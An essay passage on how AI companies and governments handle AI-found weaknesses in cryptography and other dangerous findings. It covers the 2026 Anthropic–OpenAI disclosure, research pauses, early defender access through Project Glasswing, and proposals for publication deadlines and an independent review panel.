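A model that finds a flaw in an encryption system may have found a way to read other people's messages. Whether to publish the flaw depends mainly on whether anyone relies on the system.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic could describe both openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because neither affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at such work, because the world was replacing its old algorithms and still choosing the new ones. Biology has no equivalent, because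 people cannot choose a different design for the human body.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

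This follows the pattern of coordinated disclosure, except that no single company can issue the repair. Too many banks, hospitals and websites use the older algorithms for anyone to warn them all privately, as Microsoft's group could with a few makers of DNA-screening software, so a public announcement was probably necessary. It was more useful than the 2011 bird flu warning because the replacement already existed.

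On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to speed up the switch to the new standards. The government was responding to what the companies had told it privately, so this is a documented benefit of private disclosure rather than of publication. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

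Attackers also learned that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and that the newer standards do not share them. This is valuable because someone can otherwise spend years looking for a mathematical weakness that isn't there. The companies may have withheld the dates because the dates would show how quickly a model of a given strength had succeeded. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an eavesdropper can also store messages now and read them after learning the method, so switching to the newer standards later would not protect those messages.

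Telling people so little caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Outsiders also could not check the December claim, because they had neither code nor proof. In July, anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, but the subtler AES result was harder to judge. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. Governments did provide some assurance in December, which was missing when Arnon announced his toxin. After an American briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

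### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosure but not about the research itself. She thinks people should trust a cryptographic system only if it survives serious attempts to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her argument with approval.

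By then, however, Anthropic had reportedly stopped much of this work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long halt, because a pause binds only those who agree to it, and a foreign laboratory can study the same mathematics. A short pause is easier to defend. Defenders already have one set of weaknesses to deal with, and only a few companies appear to have models strong enough to find more. If those companies' rivals are a year behind, a six-month pause could give defenders time to catch up without giving attackers much opportunity. But the pause should not cover the new standards, because everyone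 is about to depend on them and it is much better to find a flaw before the switch than after it.

### Giving defenders the model first

When the danger is a model's general skill at finding flaws, a company can give defenders early access to the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

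It is unclear how much the head start helped defenders. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. If Epoch AI is right, the restriction may have hindered attackers more than it helped defenders. A better measure of the benefit would be how many serious flaws the selected organisations fixed before attackers had a comparable model.

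OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A head start does not directly help organisations that are not on the list. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Many hospitals have too few security staff to do much with an advanced model. They depend on suppliers to repair their software, so a programme like Glasswing protects the most people if it starts with the makers of widely used software. Hospitals still have to install the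 repairs, and many will be slow.

### Publishing measurements and warnings

Researchers who run uplift trials publish measurements of how dangerous AI models are. Hong's and Zhang's teams both justify publishing mainly on the grounds that the results are useful to people who set the rules. Without published trials, companies would be almost the only judges of their own products. The laboratory trial used harmless tasks to limit the hazard, so its readers learn how often novices succeeded but not how to make a virus.

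This justification is stronger for AI research than it was for the bird flu papers. Acting on their warning required better surveillance and faster vaccines, which governments mostly did not pay for. A developer that learns its model helps novices can tighten the safeguards within days if it runs the model itself. Anthropic could have strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 after a private briefing on such trials, but publication lets outsiders ask other companies why they have not done the same.

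A published table that ranks models by how well they explain dangerous virology would show an attacker which one to use, and if the best were an open-weight model, nobody could correct it afterwards. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing overall results and giving the questions, transcripts and model-by-model scores only to developers and government testers. They should also report failures as prominently as successes. The American warnings that interested al-Qaeda made biological weapons sound simple, whereas a trial in which most novices failed suggests that the work is difficult.

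### Rediscovery, secrecy and profit

Critics of withholding often argue that rivals will soon find the same thing, and AI's short history supports them. Students repeated GPT-2 within months, and two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography, though they did not say in their statement whether these were the same ones. But a delay of months can be enough if defenders have something to finish in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI need less than seven months to replace their own cryptography, although most organisations will need longer.

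The argument against withholding is stronger for training methods, because no specific fix will be ready when the secret gets out. The delay helps only if developers and governments use it to improve safeguards. The company that keeps a method secret also keeps using it, so secrecy slows only its rivals.

Secrecy can also hide risks from outsiders, as the METR redactions show. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access like an employee's, and requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. This is better than publishing a summary and asking readers to trust it, but the company still chooses its evaluators and decides what they may publish.

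Biology offers the least guidance on the commercial objection. A virologist who withholds a result gives up some credit for it, so withholding it is some evidence that they believe it is dangerous. An AI company, by contrast, keeps an advantage over its competitors when it withholds a training method. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, which gave them more reason to protect such advantages. Anthropic may believe that its redactions make the world safer, but it would have had good commercial reasons to make many of them even if it didn't.

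White cites both commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers as reasons for the same redactions. A company could instead record a reason for each redaction, and its evaluator could publish how many redactions the evaluator considered necessary for safety. Readers could then see how much of the secrecy served the public rather than the company, without learning anything about the methods.

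### Who should decide

In biology, authors, journals and funders shared the decision about what to publish. A leading AI company pays for its own research and can publish on its own website, so it doesn't need an editor's permission or risk losing a grant. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They wanted institutions that would give publication decisions legitimacy, but seven years later companies still make most of these decisions themselves.

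Cryptography is becoming an exception. Faisal reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work. The rules would also limit customers' use of commercial AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and let the agency see any significant finding first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

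Some government involvement is justified, because two companies should not decide alone when to tell the world that its cryptography is weak. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it can gain from a flaw that stays secret. The health agencies that wanted Arnon's bacteria had no comparable use for them. People in every country rely on the same algorithms, and most of them have no say in what an American agency does with early knowledge of a flaw.

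Under a better arrangement, the finders would send each finding at the same time to an agency whose only job is defence. They would have to publish by a set date unless an independent panel agreed to an extension. Researchers who find software flaws commonly set such deadlines to stop companies from ignoring the problem, and Keim proposed an expiry date for the botulinum secret. For cryptography, the panel could base the date on how many important systems had switched to the new standards. The panel would also need members from outside the United States and the power to hear from researchers who think a secret has lasted too long.
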